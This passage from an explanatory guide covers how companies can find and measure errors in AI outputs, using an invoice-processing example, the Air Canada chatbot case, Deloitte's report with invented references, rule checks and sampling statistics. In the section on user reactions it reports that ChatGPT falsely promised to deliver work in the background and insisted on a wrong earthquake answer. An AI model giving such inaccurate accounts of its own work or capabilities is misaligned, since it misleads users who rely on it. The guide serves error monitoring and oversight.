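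The supervisor started her look-back at the model change because it was a likely cause of the mistake, but she hasn't confirmed that it was. She should also re-check some credit notes from before week four. If the old version made the same mistake about as often, she has to look further back. If it rarely did, the new version is the most likely cause, unless somebody rewrote the prompt in the same week.

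Each missing field would have stopped her at a different point:

| If the log lacked | The supervisor couldn't |
|---|---|
| Input | Find the credit notes that the system had labelled as invoices |
| Source documents retrieved | Rule out a supplier record or accounting rule that led the system astray |
| Instructions | Rule out a change to the prompt |
| Model and version | Narrow the search to the period since the update |
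| Output | Tell the system's mistakes from the clerk's |
| Human edits | Discover that the clerk had caught 6 of the 40 |
| Who accepted it, and when | Ask what that person saw on the screen, or whether they knew the rule for credit notes |
| Identifier of the business record | Trace the 34 wrong entries to payments and recover the money |

### Who reports an error, and who doesn't

The look-back began with a phone call. Other signals also arrive after the system has produced an output: corrections by the clerk, payments that the bank returns or the company reverses, and reconciliations, in which someone compares the company's accounts with a bank or supplier statement. The company should attach each of these signals to the relevant log entry. They are easy to collect and often reveal errors that somebody cares about, but they miss errors that nobody had a reason to look for and report.

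Suppliers are more likely to report being underpaid than overpaid. Suppose the system gets 60 amounts wrong in a month, 30 too low and 30 too high. If suppliers report 80% of the underpayments and 10% of the overpayments, the company hears about 24 underpayments and 3 overpayments. A manager who sees only the complaints will think that the system nearly always underpays. If somebody then adjusts the system so that it errs upwards, complaints will fall while the company loses more money. The supplier who rang about the credit note was unusual in reporting a mistake in its own favour.

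Other signals miss different errors. A bank returns a payment sent to an account that doesn't exist, but it may well complete one sent to a real account belonging to the wrong firm. Reconciling against a supplier's full statement can reveal amounts that are too high as well as too low, so it is a better way to find wrong amounts than waiting for complaints. It won't reveal a repair wrongly charged to the equipment account, because the supplier's statement doesn't show how the customer classifies the cost. That error may not be found until an audit, if at all.

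The clerk's corrections arrive soonest, but an edit doesn't always mean the output was wrong. She may have expanded an abbreviation, or changed a right value to a wrong one. Asking her the reason for each edit would help to separate these cases, provided she can answer with one click. Having to type made reviewers in the emissions experiment flag fewer values.

Delay also distorts any chart of reported errors. By week nine, suppliers have had six weeks to query an entry from week three and only a few days to query one from week eight, so the latest weeks nearly always look best. A fairer comparison counts only the errors reported within, say, 30 days of each entry, and leaves out entries that are less than 30 days old.

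### Reading users' reactions

A chatbot's users often react within the conversation. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses these reactions to find faults in ChatGPT that nobody had thought to test for. AI models scan past conversations and pick out those where the user's mood gets worse. They then check whether something ChatGPT did might have caused the change, quote the evidence and group similar faults.

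Conversations in which the mood worsened were roughly twice as likely to contain a breach of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. In one, a user had felt a strong earthquake and asked where it was centred. ChatGPT confidently described a different earthquake and stuck to its answer when the user objected. In another, ChatGPT promised to work in the background and deliver the result later. It couldn't do this, and the user waited for hours.

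More capable models were better at finding real problems without raising false alarms. GPT-5 did better than o3, which did better than o1. Using only the conversations, the method also found known differences between versions of ChatGPT, such as GPT-5 being less chatty than GPT-4o. This is a useful sanity check, although differences that people have already complained about are easier to find than new ones.

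Sheahan doesn't give the underlying rates, so "twice as likely" could still mean a small share of conversations. If 1% of other conversations contained a breach, 2% of those with a worsening mood would. A worsening mood therefore only narrows the search, and the models still have to identify what went wrong, if anything did. Their scores come from a test set with more problem cases than ordinary traffic, so they don't measure how many false alarms would accompany each real fault in daily use. The method also covers only users whose settings allow OpenAI to use their conversations.

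The bigger limitation for a business is that the user has to react to the error. One user asked ChatGPT for an Excel macro (a small program inside a spreadsheet) to delete certain data. The request could have meant either some cells or whole rows. ChatGPT assumed whole rows, and the user discovered the loss after running the macro. Sheahan says the fault would have been difficult to detect without the user's complaint. If the macro had deleted only a few rows that the user didn't miss, there might have been no complaint to find.

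In another case, ChatGPT had polished a message asking someone for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The method flagged the conversation only because the user seemed distressed, and Sheahan calls it "a fortunate catch". The models did find some faults that users apparently hadn't noticed, but they searched only conversations in which something had already upset the user. They would not search a conversation in which a customer happily accepted a wrong answer.

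### Air Canada learned of its chatbot's error from a customer

On 11 November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but a page on the same website said that the policy didn't cover requests made after travel. Moffatt believed the chatbot, bought the tickets, and had no obvious reason to be frustrated until the airline refused the refund.

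According to the ruling in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), Moffatt applied for the refund on 17 November 2022 and sent the airline a screenshot of the chatbot's answer on 5 February 2023. On 8 February, 89 days after the wrong answer, a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said that the airline had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot. On 14 February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to ensure that its chatbot was accurate, and ordered it to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

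The record of the chatbot's wrong answer was a screenshot from the customer, Moffatt. The ruling mentions no log from Air Canada. The airline didn't tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, so it may not have been a language model. Without the screenshot, Moffatt would have had much less to show the airline or the tribunal.

But a screenshot covers only one conversation. Other customers may have asked about bereavement fares and received the same answer, and some of them may have given up when the airline refused. With a log, Air Canada could have searched for all of these conversations, as the invoice company searched for credit notes, though the ruling doesn't record whether it tried.

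### Deloitte's invented references

Deloitte's errors surfaced much faster because they were in a public document with footnotes. Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations had hired the consulting firm to review the welfare system described earlier. The department published the review on 14 August 2025, according to its secretary, quoted by the news site Region (2025). Eight days later, a journalist asked about books and articles cited in it that didn't seem to exist.

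Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, spotted the errors in the Deloitte report. According to *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (Paoli, 2025), Rudge came across a book attributed to his colleague Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor. He had never heard of the book, and its title was outside her field. Relying on a reader to notice the error worked here because Rudge knew what Crawford wrote about.

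Deloitte's own staff had missed it. In a letter of 2 September, later released by the Department of Finance (2025), the firm said that staff had reviewed the AI output and corrected some errors but not all. Six weeks later, its chief executive wrote in a letter of apology to the employment department that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025).

Emails released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) also show a hint of the problem before publication. On 1 July, an official sent Deloitte a list of broken links in the footnotes, three of which led to a "page not found" error. The official called them formatting issues, which was reasonable because several of the other links only had a stray space in the address. But a dead link is also a reason to check that the source exists.

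Deloitte's first review of the errors was too narrow. On the evening of the journalist's enquiry, it told the department that the errors were limited to footnotes and the reference list, and it supplied corrections for the works the journalist had named. Five days later, the journalist asked about a quotation attributed to a federal judge. Neither the quotation nor the paragraphs cited for it appeared in the court's orders. One reported error should prompt a check of everything the same process was used for, which Deloitte had not yet done.

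The department's files also contain a later check of each citation, which marked about a third of the roughly 140 entries for the final report as needing review. Some had trivial errors, such as a wrong year, while others cited sources that didn't exist. Five footnotes gave the same wrong number for an Ombudsman's report, but the check flagged only three of them and passed the other two as accurate. Deloitte delivered a corrected report on 26 September, and the page for the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) records that another corrected version replaced it on 3 February 2026.

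Deloitte could identify what its staff had used ChatGPT and MyAssist, the firm's own platform built on OpenAI models, to do. Staff had pasted in a summary of a court case to be shortened, and a source list with draft citations to be completed and formatted. It's unclear from the letter whether this information came from a log or from people's memories.

The two tasks that produced the errors were not part of the AI use that the department had approved. It had agreed to AI for analysing computer code, after Deloitte submitted a proposal setting out the risks and safeguards. Both tasks came at the end of the project and must have looked clerical. A company that logs only its important AI systems would miss uses like these.

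In its letter of 8 September, the department complained that nobody had told it that AI caused the errors, and noted Deloitte's admission that it hadn't followed its own policy on telling clients about AI use (Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, 2025, second set of files). The department asked Deloitte to return the final instalment of A$97,587, and a spokesperson later confirmed the refund to CFO Dive.

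How much the errors mattered is still disputed. Deloitte maintains that the corrections don't affect its findings. HCAMag's *Deloitte's AI mess just got worse* reports that Rudge pointed out that the new version replaced single invented references with several real ones, which suggested that the original claims had no clear source. A record of which document supported each claim, kept during writing, could have done much to settle the dispute.

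By December, officials were asking other departments whether they had concerns about Deloitte's work, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025). This kind of look-back relies on people remembering or noticing problems. With a list of the documents that AI had helped to write, officials could have checked those directly.

### Privacy, retention and personal accounts

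A log complete enough for a look-back contains information the company has to protect. The invoice log would hold bank details, the names and addresses of self-employed suppliers, and a record of every decision the clerk makes. The company can reduce the risk by linking to the archived invoice instead of storing a second copy, and by limiting who can read the log. It should also prevent the people whose work the log records from altering it, and tell them what it is for. Clerks who suspect that managers rank them by their edits may start editing to improve their ranking.

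Chatbot logs are harder to handle because customers can type anything, including news of a death in the family. Removing names and other personal details makes the log safer to keep, but it can also remove information a reviewer needs to judge an answer.

The company has to keep the log for longer than errors take to surface. Air Canada's error was admitted after three months and ruled on after fifteen, and two of the faults in the welfare system lasted more than five years. For invoices, it is probably sensible to keep the log at least until the auditors have finished with that year's accounts. Privacy law may require the company to delete personal data sooner, while other laws require logs to be kept for some AI systems. One compromise is to delete the contents early and keep the model version, the edits and the payment number. The company could still count known errors by version, but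 it could no longer search for credit notes.

The company's log does not cover work that staff do through personal accounts. If an employee pastes a supplier's letter into a chatbot at home and copies the reply into an email, nobody can search the log for that reply when a fault is found later. The company may also have no right to inspect the account, and it has lost control of the supplier's data.

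A written rule may not be enough to prevent this. Deloitte had trained its team in responsible AI use, had a policy on telling clients, and ran an in-house platform that kept prompts and responses in a private cloud. The team still used ChatGPT as well, and nobody told the client. It isn't clear from the letter what kind of account they used. A company will probably do better by giving staff an approved tool that logs automatically and is at least as convenient as the one on their phones. It can also ask them to mark any document that AI helped to write. Some use will still be hidden, and an error rate calculated from the log won't include those outputs.

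## Checking every output automatically against rules and sources

A rule check automatically tests an output against a fixed condition, such as whether a total adds up. Ordinary software can run it on every entry before anyone pays, so the invoice company doesn't have to wait for a supplier to phone about a mistake.

Checking 10,000 entries against ten rules takes 100,000 comparisons, which a computer finishes in seconds. Most rules need no reference answer, because they compare parts of the entry with each other or with records the company already has. Writing the rules, keeping them up to date and dealing with correct entries that fail them take more work than running the checks.

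### Six kinds of check

The table lists the checks roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Check | Invoice example | An error it can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Format and required fields | The date is a real date, and no field is empty | The delivery date entered as the invoice date |
| Plausible range | The amount is no more than five times the supplier's average | €1,540 entered as €1,450 |
| Totals that must agree | Net plus tax equals the total | An invoice in dollars entered in euros |
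| Look-up in a trusted register | The supplier and bank account match the supplier register | The complete details of another supplier with a similar name |
| Comparison with the source | The amount appears on the invoice beside "Total due" | A repair charged to the equipment account, which the invoice doesn't mention |
| Recomputation by ordinary software | The due date equals the invoice date plus the agreed payment period | A due date worked out correctly from a wrong invoice date |

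Checks generally get stronger as they use more information from outside the output. *Validation levels* (Morente-Oria, 2025) sets out a similar order for European official statistics, from checks on the file format to checks against data held by other organisations. But the outside information has to be independent of the source the AI system used. Bank details copied from an out-of-date supplier register will still match that register, so the company should compare the register with the details on the invoice.

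The first five checks test conditions that every correct entry should meet but that a wrong entry can also meet. For example, an entry's net and tax can add up to its total even if it names the wrong supplier. Morente-Oria (2025) writes in *Definitions*, a companion page, that data that pass validation may still be incorrect, but data that fail are certain to be. The second claim is true only of hard rules, which hold for logical or mathematical reasons. An unusually high amount breaks a soft rule, so it is suspicious but may still be correct.

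Recalculating a value can show that it is correct, but only if the inputs and the formula are right. Software that recalculates tax at the standard rate will confirm a wrong figure for goods taxed at a reduced rate. Even a mathematical proof has this limit. In *Automation and Validation*, Cook recalls looking into aircraft collision-avoidance software that came with a formal proof. The proof assumed that objects fly at exactly constant speed and altitude.

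### How much format and totals reveal

As in the cheque study, the 21 models tested in *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) rarely failed a format check, even when their values were wrong. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model since superseded, kept to the required format 99.3% of the time, but only 79.8% of its values were right. The scoring was strict ("United States" instead of "American" counted as wrong), so these figures probably overstate the errors that would matter to a business.

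Developers can also force a model to produce the required format, but then a format check no longer catches any errors. In a test of small models in *The Constraint Tax* (2026), forcing the format raised the share of well-formed answers from 61.5% to 100%. But the share that were well-formed and wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9%, partly because wrong answers that would have failed the format check now passed it. Accuracy also fell, from 19.7% to 11.0%. This drop may be specific to those models and tasks, since *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports no change in accuracy for two models whose output was already well-formed, and a small gain for a third.

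Totals reveal more. Hemmer, Coustaty and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Information Extraction from Transactional Documents*, trained a small language model to extract data from shop receipts. They then checked the format, whether each value appeared in the receipt's text, and whether the sums agreed. On one collection of receipts, 85% passed every rule. Of those, 83.5% were correct in every field, compared with 74% of all the receipts. These percentages imply the following for every 100 receipts:

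| | Passed every rule | Failed a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in every field | 71 | 3 |
| Wrong somewhere | 14 | 12 |

The rules therefore caught 12 of the 26 wrong receipts, or 46%. The 3 false alarms are not surprising, because 3.5% of the receipts in that collection broke the rules even after a person had labelled them. Some had commas and decimal points mixed up, some were partly unreadable, and a few didn't add up because the shop had made a mistake.

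Hemmer and colleagues' rules allowed a tolerance of 0.5% for rounding, which would let through an error of up to €50 on a €10,000 invoice. The software also skipped any sum with a missing field, so a model could pass by extracting very little. Before training, the same model passed every rule on a quarter of the receipts, and none of those was fully correct. The company should check that all required fields are filled in before it relies on the sum checks.

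A total that doesn't match its parts also helps locate the error. *Information Extraction From Fiscal Documents Using LLMs* (Aggarwal, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to extract budget tables published by the Indian state of Karnataka. The researchers had no reference answers, so they checked the extracted figures against the totals that the tables gave at several levels. Of 2,311 checks, 1,952 (84%) passed, and the researchers could trace the failures to particular pages and rows. One check can cover many figures and two errors can cancel out, so the 16% of checks that failed is not the share of figures that were wrong.

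### Does the source exist, and does it support the claim?

For a payment entry, the source is the invoice. The method in *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) searches the document for each extracted value and scores the value higher if it appears near the right label, such as "Amount Due". The label matters because the invoice also contains a delivery date. If the AI extracted that date by mistake, a search for the date alone would still find it.

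When a letter or report cites outside sources, ordinary software can test whether the cited web pages exist. A similar search of a library catalogue might have exposed the invented books in Deloitte's report. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested 53,090 web addresses cited by ten AI systems. Depending on the system, 3% to 13% of the addresses didn't load and weren't in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and most of these had probably never existed.

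When the researchers gave three models a tool for checking their own links, confirmed dead links fell to under 1%. Another 10% to 20% remained undecided, often because a website blocked automated visitors or charged for access. The researchers opened 600 of the undecided links in a real browser and found that 89% were live or blocked. A company that treated every undecided link as fabricated would raise many false alarms.

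A cited page can exist without supporting the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) checked research reports by 14 models for whether the links worked, whether the pages were on topic and whether they supported the claims. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the pages were on topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims, depending on the model. A checking model, which is an AI model that judges another model's output, did the last two checks. It counted uncertain cases as unsupported, so the true shares of supported claims may be somewhat higher.

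When Onweller and colleagues raised GPT-5.4's limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17%. The shares of working links and relevant pages stayed above 92% throughout, so a company that monitored only its links would have seen almost no change.

### The rules catch 80 of the 200 errors

Suppose the invoice company runs four rules on its 10,000 monthly entries, and no entry fails more than one of them.

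| Rule | Wrong entries caught | Correct entries flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Net plus tax must equal the total | 36 | 20 |
| The supplier must be in the register | 18 | 15 |
| The supplier must not have used the invoice number before | 14 | 3 |
| The amount must be no more than five times the supplier's average | 12 | 60 |
| All four | 80 | 98 |

The rules catch 80 of the 200 wrong entries, or 40%. Someone has to look at all 178 flagged entries, which takes about 15 hours at five minutes each. Of the 9,822 entries that pass, 120 are still wrong, an error rate of 1.2% compared with 2% among all entries.

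Results depend on how each rule is worded. The system in *Automated Invoice Data Extraction* (2025) finds duplicate invoices by comparing hashes, which are short codes calculated from data. If the hash is calculated from the file itself, a second scan of the same paper invoice will have a different hash and pass as new. Comparing the supplier and invoice number avoids that problem, but fails if the AI system misreads a digit.

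The remaining 120 entries are well-formed and plausible. For example, the system charges the office cleaning bill to the warehouse's cost centre (the part of the business that bears the cost). The supplier, amount, tax and bank details are correct, and both cost centres exist. To find the error, someone has to know which building the cleaners cleaned. The clerk may miss it too, since reviewers in the emissions experiment caught only 31% of the errors that depended on knowing a definition.

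The main weakness of rule checks is that they catch only the errors that someone foresaw. The company could write a rule that assigns each cleaning contract to a building, but only after somebody realised that the system confuses the contracts. The credit note booked as an invoice would probably have passed all four rules. After the supplier's phone call, the company could add a fifth rule that any document containing the words "credit note" must produce a credit. Such errors are a good source of new rules, but other checks have to find them first.

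### How tight to set a limit

The rule on unusual amounts produces 60 of the 98 false alarms, so the company might reconsider the limit of five times the average. Suppose 20 of the 200 wrong entries have a wrong amount that the other three rules miss. Each false alarm costs €3 of the clerk's time, and each wrong amount that gets through costs the company €500 on average.

| Flag amounts above | False alarms | Wrong amounts caught | Cost of each extra error caught |
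|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times the average | 10 | 8 | €4 |
| 5 times | 60 | 12 | €38 |
| 3 times | 460 | 14 | €600 |
| 2 times | 1,360 | 15 | €2,700 |

Tightening the limit from ten times the average to five catches four more errors for an extra €150, which is well worth it. Tightening it again to three times catches two more for another €1,200, which is more than the €1,000 those two errors would have cost. Five times the average is therefore the best of these four limits.

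The company has to look at the cost of catching each extra error, because the average cost is misleading. At twice the supplier's average, it would spend €4,080 to catch 15 errors. That averages €272 per error, well below the €500 saved by catching one, but the fifteenth error alone would cost €2,700 to find.

To fill in such a table, the company can test each limit on past log entries and count how many it flags. Counting the errors caught is harder, because the company knows about only the errors that somebody found. Large errors are probably easier to find, so the test will tend to make every limit look more effective than it is. Limits also don't transfer well between kinds of data. Morente-Oria gives a 10% change from the previous period as an example limit for official statistics. That might suit a country's population, but a supplier's bill can easily double from one month to the next.

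### Checking 77,272 claims in investment memos

Rules can check prose too, once software has split it into separate claims. In *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026) had four AI systems write 1,440 memos covering 30 public companies over 12 quarters. The systems ran on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and qwen3.8-flash. Each received the company's official documents for the quarter and was told to use nothing else.

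Software then extracted 77,272 claims and checked them against the same documents. It looked up reported figures, recalculated growth rates and searched the text for stated causes. Before comparing two figures, it checked that they covered the same period, measure and accounting basis, since a quarterly profit figure can differ from an annual one without contradicting it.

The documents contradicted only 1.17% to 1.77% of the claims, depending on the system. But a memo contained about 50 to 60 claims, and 37% to 41% of the memos had at least one such error. Errors clustered here too. The affected memos from the GPT-5.5 system had an average of three each. If the errors had been independent, about 68% of that system's memos would have contained at least one, instead of 37%.

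One memo about Home Depot, an American retailer, said in three sections that the company hadn't disclosed its comparable sales growth, but the earnings release gave it as 0.8%. Wrong statements of this kind made up 132 of the GPT-5.5 system's 402 contradicted claims. A check that only looked up the memo's figures in the source would have missed them because they contain no figure. The equivalent error in invoice processing is leaving the discount field empty when the invoice shows a discount.

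Human reviewers examined 200 of the claims the software had marked as contradicted, 50 from each system, and agreed with it on 188 (94%), so few of its flags were wrong. It's unclear how many errors the software missed. Luo and colleagues also audited claims it had marked as verified, but their paper has unfilled placeholders where the results should be.

The software fully verified only 37% to 47% of the claims and left 5% to 11% unresolved. An investment practitioner who read some of the memos closely found the error of presenting something that happened after the quarter as an established fact. Such a claim can easily end up in the unresolved group because nothing in that quarter's documents contradicts it. A company using this method would need someone to read the unresolved claims as well as the contradicted ones.

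## Estimating the error rate from a random sample

Four rules catch 80 of the invoice company's 200 wrong entries and miss the other 120. A real company would know only about the 80. To estimate the total, it can pick some entries at random, work out the right answer for each, and count how many are wrong. If every entry had a known chance of being picked, the estimate covers all the entries, including those nobody checked.

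Suppose the company checks 400 entries a month. At five minutes each, this takes about 33 hours, compared with over 830 hours for all 10,000.

### Choosing the entries

The company first has to decide which outputs the error rate should cover. It can sample the entries as the AI system proposed them to measure the system's own error rate, or sample them after the rules and the clerk have dealt with them to measure escaped errors. If the output log holds both the original entries and the later edits, one sample can measure both. The example here uses the entries as the system proposed them.

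The list also has to be complete. If the system produced no entry for an invoice, that invoice won't appear in a list of entries, so a company that wants to count those failures should draw its sample from the invoices it received.

To draw the sample, someone can give every entry in the month's log a random number in a spreadsheet, sort by that number and take the first 400. Several easier methods don't work as well:

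- The first 400 entries of the month may come mostly from suppliers who bill on the first.
- One whole day's batch may contain thirty invoices in the same confusing layout, or none, because errors cluster.
- A person who picks entries "at random" by eye will tend to pick ones that look interesting.

If the scan for a chosen entry is missing, the checker should record that entry as unresolved. Replacing it with an easier one would remove from the sample the kind of invoice that the system may have misread.

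A precise estimate of the error rate depends on choosing the entries at random. Suppose 8 of the 400 checked entries are wrong. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), a paper on auditing AI outputs with few human checks, separates what the checked outputs establish by themselves from what random selection adds. By themselves, the 400 results show only that between 8 and 9,608 of the 10,000 entries are wrong, because each of the other 9,600 could be right or wrong. Random selection makes the range much narrower because a random sample would be very unlikely to contain only 8 errors if thousands of entries were wrong. That argument fails if somebody chose the entries in any other way.

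### Marking them without seeing the AI's answer

A marking guide is a written set of rules for deciding whether an output is wrong. It explains how the company's standard of correctness applies to difficult cases, preferably before anyone disagrees about them.

| Case | Mark |
|---|---|
| The supplier's name is abbreviated, but the supplier number is right | Correct |
| Everything matches the invoice, but the account breaks the accounting rules | Wrong |
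| Two fields in the same entry are wrong | One wrong entry |
| The invoice contains a mistake, and the entry copies it faithfully | Correct, but tell the supplier |
| The scan is too poor to read | Unresolved |

Unresolved entries need their own line in the results. If 8 of the 400 are wrong and another 12 are unresolved, the error rate in the sample could be anything from 2% to 5%.

The checker then opens the invoice and types the ten fields into a blank form as the reference answer, and software compares them with the AI system's entry. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) recommends a similar method for studies that use automatic scoring. Raters follow a written guide, don't see the automatic scores, and independently mark some of the same cases so that the researchers can report how often the raters agree. If two raters often disagree about invoices, they probably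 need a clearer guide.

Checkers make mistakes too, and when errors are rare, their false alarms distort the estimate most. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) makes this point about AI models that label content, but the arithmetic is the same for people. Suppose a checker catches 90% of wrong entries and wrongly fails 1% of correct ones. If the true error rate is 2%, she will report about 2.8%. If the true rate is 0.2%, she will report about 1.2%, roughly six times the true rate, because most of the entries she fails will be correct.

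To avoid counting correct entries as errors, someone can re-examine every entry marked wrong. In a sample of 400, that might be eleven entries, or about an hour's work. This won't catch errors that the first checker missed.

### How many entries to check

If a share p of all entries is wrong, the chance that a random sample of n entries contains at least one error is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a system gets 2% of entries wrong, a random sample of 50 has a 64% chance of containing at least one error. More than a third of such samples contain none, so a manager who checks 50 entries and finds nothing wrong could still have a system that makes 200 errors in 10,000 entries a month.

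| True error rate | Chance that 50 entries include an error | Entries needed for a 95% chance of including one |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 64% | 149 |
| 1% | 39% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 22% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 5% | about 3,000 |

The same formula gives an upper limit on the error rate when a sample contains no errors. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, so if a sample of n entries contains no errors, the error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. This is called the rule of three. For a sample of 300 entries, the limit is about 1%, which still allows up to 100 wrong invoices a month.

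*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons reporting a series of more than 30 operations without complications. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, adds that anyone who reads "no events" should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. If the invoice checker catches half of the errors, finding none in 300 entries shows only that the true error rate is below about 2%.

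As the bottom row of the table shows, checking 3,000 entries would take 250 hours and probably turn up only two or three errors. Random sampling is therefore a poor way to watch for rare but serious errors, such as a payment to a fraudster's account. A rule that compares the bank details on every entry with the supplier register is much better for catching these.

The size of the batch hardly affects the precision of the estimate. A sample of 400 gives almost as precise an estimate for a million entries as for 10,000, so a company that always checks 5% of its entries will check too few in a small department and more than it needs in a large one.

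### From eight errors to a range

If 8 of the 400 entries are wrong, the best estimate of the error rate is 2%. Another sample from the same month might have contained 5 errors, or 12. A 95% confidence interval is a range that allows for this variation. If the company drew many samples and calculated a range from each, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true rate.

NIST's *Confidence intervals*, a page of its statistics handbook, gives a formula by the statistician Edwin Wilson that works well for low error rates:

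(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p̂ is the share of the sample that is wrong, n is the sample size, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With 8 errors in 400, the formula gives (0.0248 ± 0.0145) ÷ 1.0096, or about 1.0% to 3.9%. The company has roughly 100 to 390 wrong invoices a month.

Many textbooks and spreadsheets use a simpler formula, p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), which would give 0.6% to 3.4%. This formula is unreliable when errors are rare. With one error in 400, the bottom of the range is below zero, and with none, the range shrinks to 0%, even though the system may still make errors.

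*Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) calculates how often the simple range contains the true rate. When the true rate is 0.5%, a range meant to contain it 95% of the time does so 94.5% of the time with a sample of 591, but only 79.2% of the time with a sample of 592. The drop comes from samples with exactly one error, for which the range just reaches 0.5% with 591 items but stops just short of it with 592. The paper recommends using Wilson's formula or one of two similar methods instead.

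A larger sample narrows the range, though slowly. Each row here assumes that 2% of the sample is wrong:

| Entries checked | Hours | Wrong | Range for the error rate | Wrong invoices a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 2 | 0.6% to 7.0% | 55 to 700 |
| 400 | 33 | 8 | 1.0% to 3.9% | 100 to 390 |
| 1,600 | 133 | 32 | 1.4% to 2.8% | 140 to 280 |

Checking four times as many outputs makes the estimated range for the error rate about half as wide. The range accounts only for the chance involved in picking the sample, not for errors the checker misses or outputs left off the list the sample was drawn from.

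### What the company can decide

Suppose the company decided in advance to tolerate an error rate of up to 3%. The sample's range is 1.0% to 3.9%, so it doesn't show whether the system meets that standard.

With a sample of 400 entries, the range will often include the 3% limit. Five errors or fewer would put the whole range below 3%, and 19 or more would put it all above. With 6 to 18 errors, the sample can't show whether the system meets the limit. A system with a true error rate of 2%, which is within the limit, would produce five errors or fewer in only about 19% of samples.

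The company therefore has to decide what to do when the range includes the limit. For entries that release payments automatically, it might require the whole range to be below the limit, and accept that a good system will sometimes need a second, larger sample. For internal notes that somebody reads anyway, it might act only if the whole range is above the limit. This decision is easier to make before anyone has seen the count, because a manager who has just bought the system may be tempted to read 1.0% to 3.9% as "about 1%".

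Checking a random sample helps the company estimate how many errors there are, but it removes very few of them. If the company corrects the 8 wrong entries it found, about 192 of the 200 will remain. Checking a random 4% of the entries removes at most about 4% of the errors. The 33 hours are worth spending only if the result can change what the company does next, such as adding another rule, using a second reader or switching to a different AI system. Reading the 8 errors closely also helps, because three of the same kind may suggest a rule that would catch the rest of that kind.

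The log also shows what the clerk did with those 8 entries. If she had corrected one of them, her detection rate might be 12%, but eight cases are far too few to tell. (Planting known errors in her queue would measure it with less work.)

### Checking costly entries more heavily

The company may care much more about a wrong payment of €50,000 than one of €50, but a plain random sample will contain few large invoices. In a stratified sample, the company divides the entries into groups and draws separately from each, so it can check a larger share of the entries in the groups that matter most.

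Suppose 1,000 of the month's entries are for more than €5,000. The company checks 200 of those and 300 of the other 9,000.

| | Over €5,000 | All others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries in the month | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Entries checked | 200 | 300 | 500 |
| Wrong entries found | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Share of checked entries wrong | 5.0% | 1.7% | 3.0% |
| Entries that each checked entry stands for | 5 | 30 | |
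| Estimated wrong entries | 50 | 150 | 200 |

The 3.0% in the last column is misleading because large invoices make up 40% of the sample but only 10% of the month's entries. The company should instead weight each group's error rate by its share of the month's entries, which gives 0.1 × 5.0% + 0.9 × 1.7% = 2.0%. Counting errors gives the same answer. Each of the 10 errors in large invoices represents 5 in the full month, and each of the 5 other errors represents 30, for an estimated total of 200 errors, or 2.0% of entries.

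Weighting matters most when the groups have very different error rates. Metzger (2026), in *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?*, studied AI translations of Buddhist scriptures from Pali, an ancient Indian language. Metzger divided the passages into three bands for sampling, from those full of stock phrases to those with rarer wording. Translations of passages with rarer wording contained errors more often. Without weighting, a sample with extra passages of this kind would overstate the error rate for the whole collection.

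In the invoice example, checking large invoices more heavily makes the estimate of the overall error rate less precise, so the 500 checks are only about as informative as 420 checks in a plain random sample. But the company also gets a usable figure for large invoices, where the error rate is probably between 2.7% and 9.0%. A plain sample of 500 would have included only about 50 large invoices. *A note on Wilson coverage intervals for proportions estimated from complex samples*, published by Statistics Canada, adapts Wilson's formula to weighted samples by changing the sample size in it. Using 420 as the sample size gives a range of about 1.0% to 3.8% for the error rate across all entries.

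A business can also group outputs by their risk of error instead of by cost. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) points out that errors in working systems are often so rare that plain random sampling wastes most of the checking effort on correct outputs. The invoice company can group its entries by whether they fail a rule. Someone already checks all 178 that fail and finds 80 errors, so the company only needs to sample the 9,822 that pass. If 5 of 400 sampled entries are wrong, it can estimate about 123 errors among the entries that pass and about 203 in total. The range for the total is about 130 to 360, compared with 100 to 390 for a plain random sample of the same size, because the errors in the fully checked group are counted rather than estimated.

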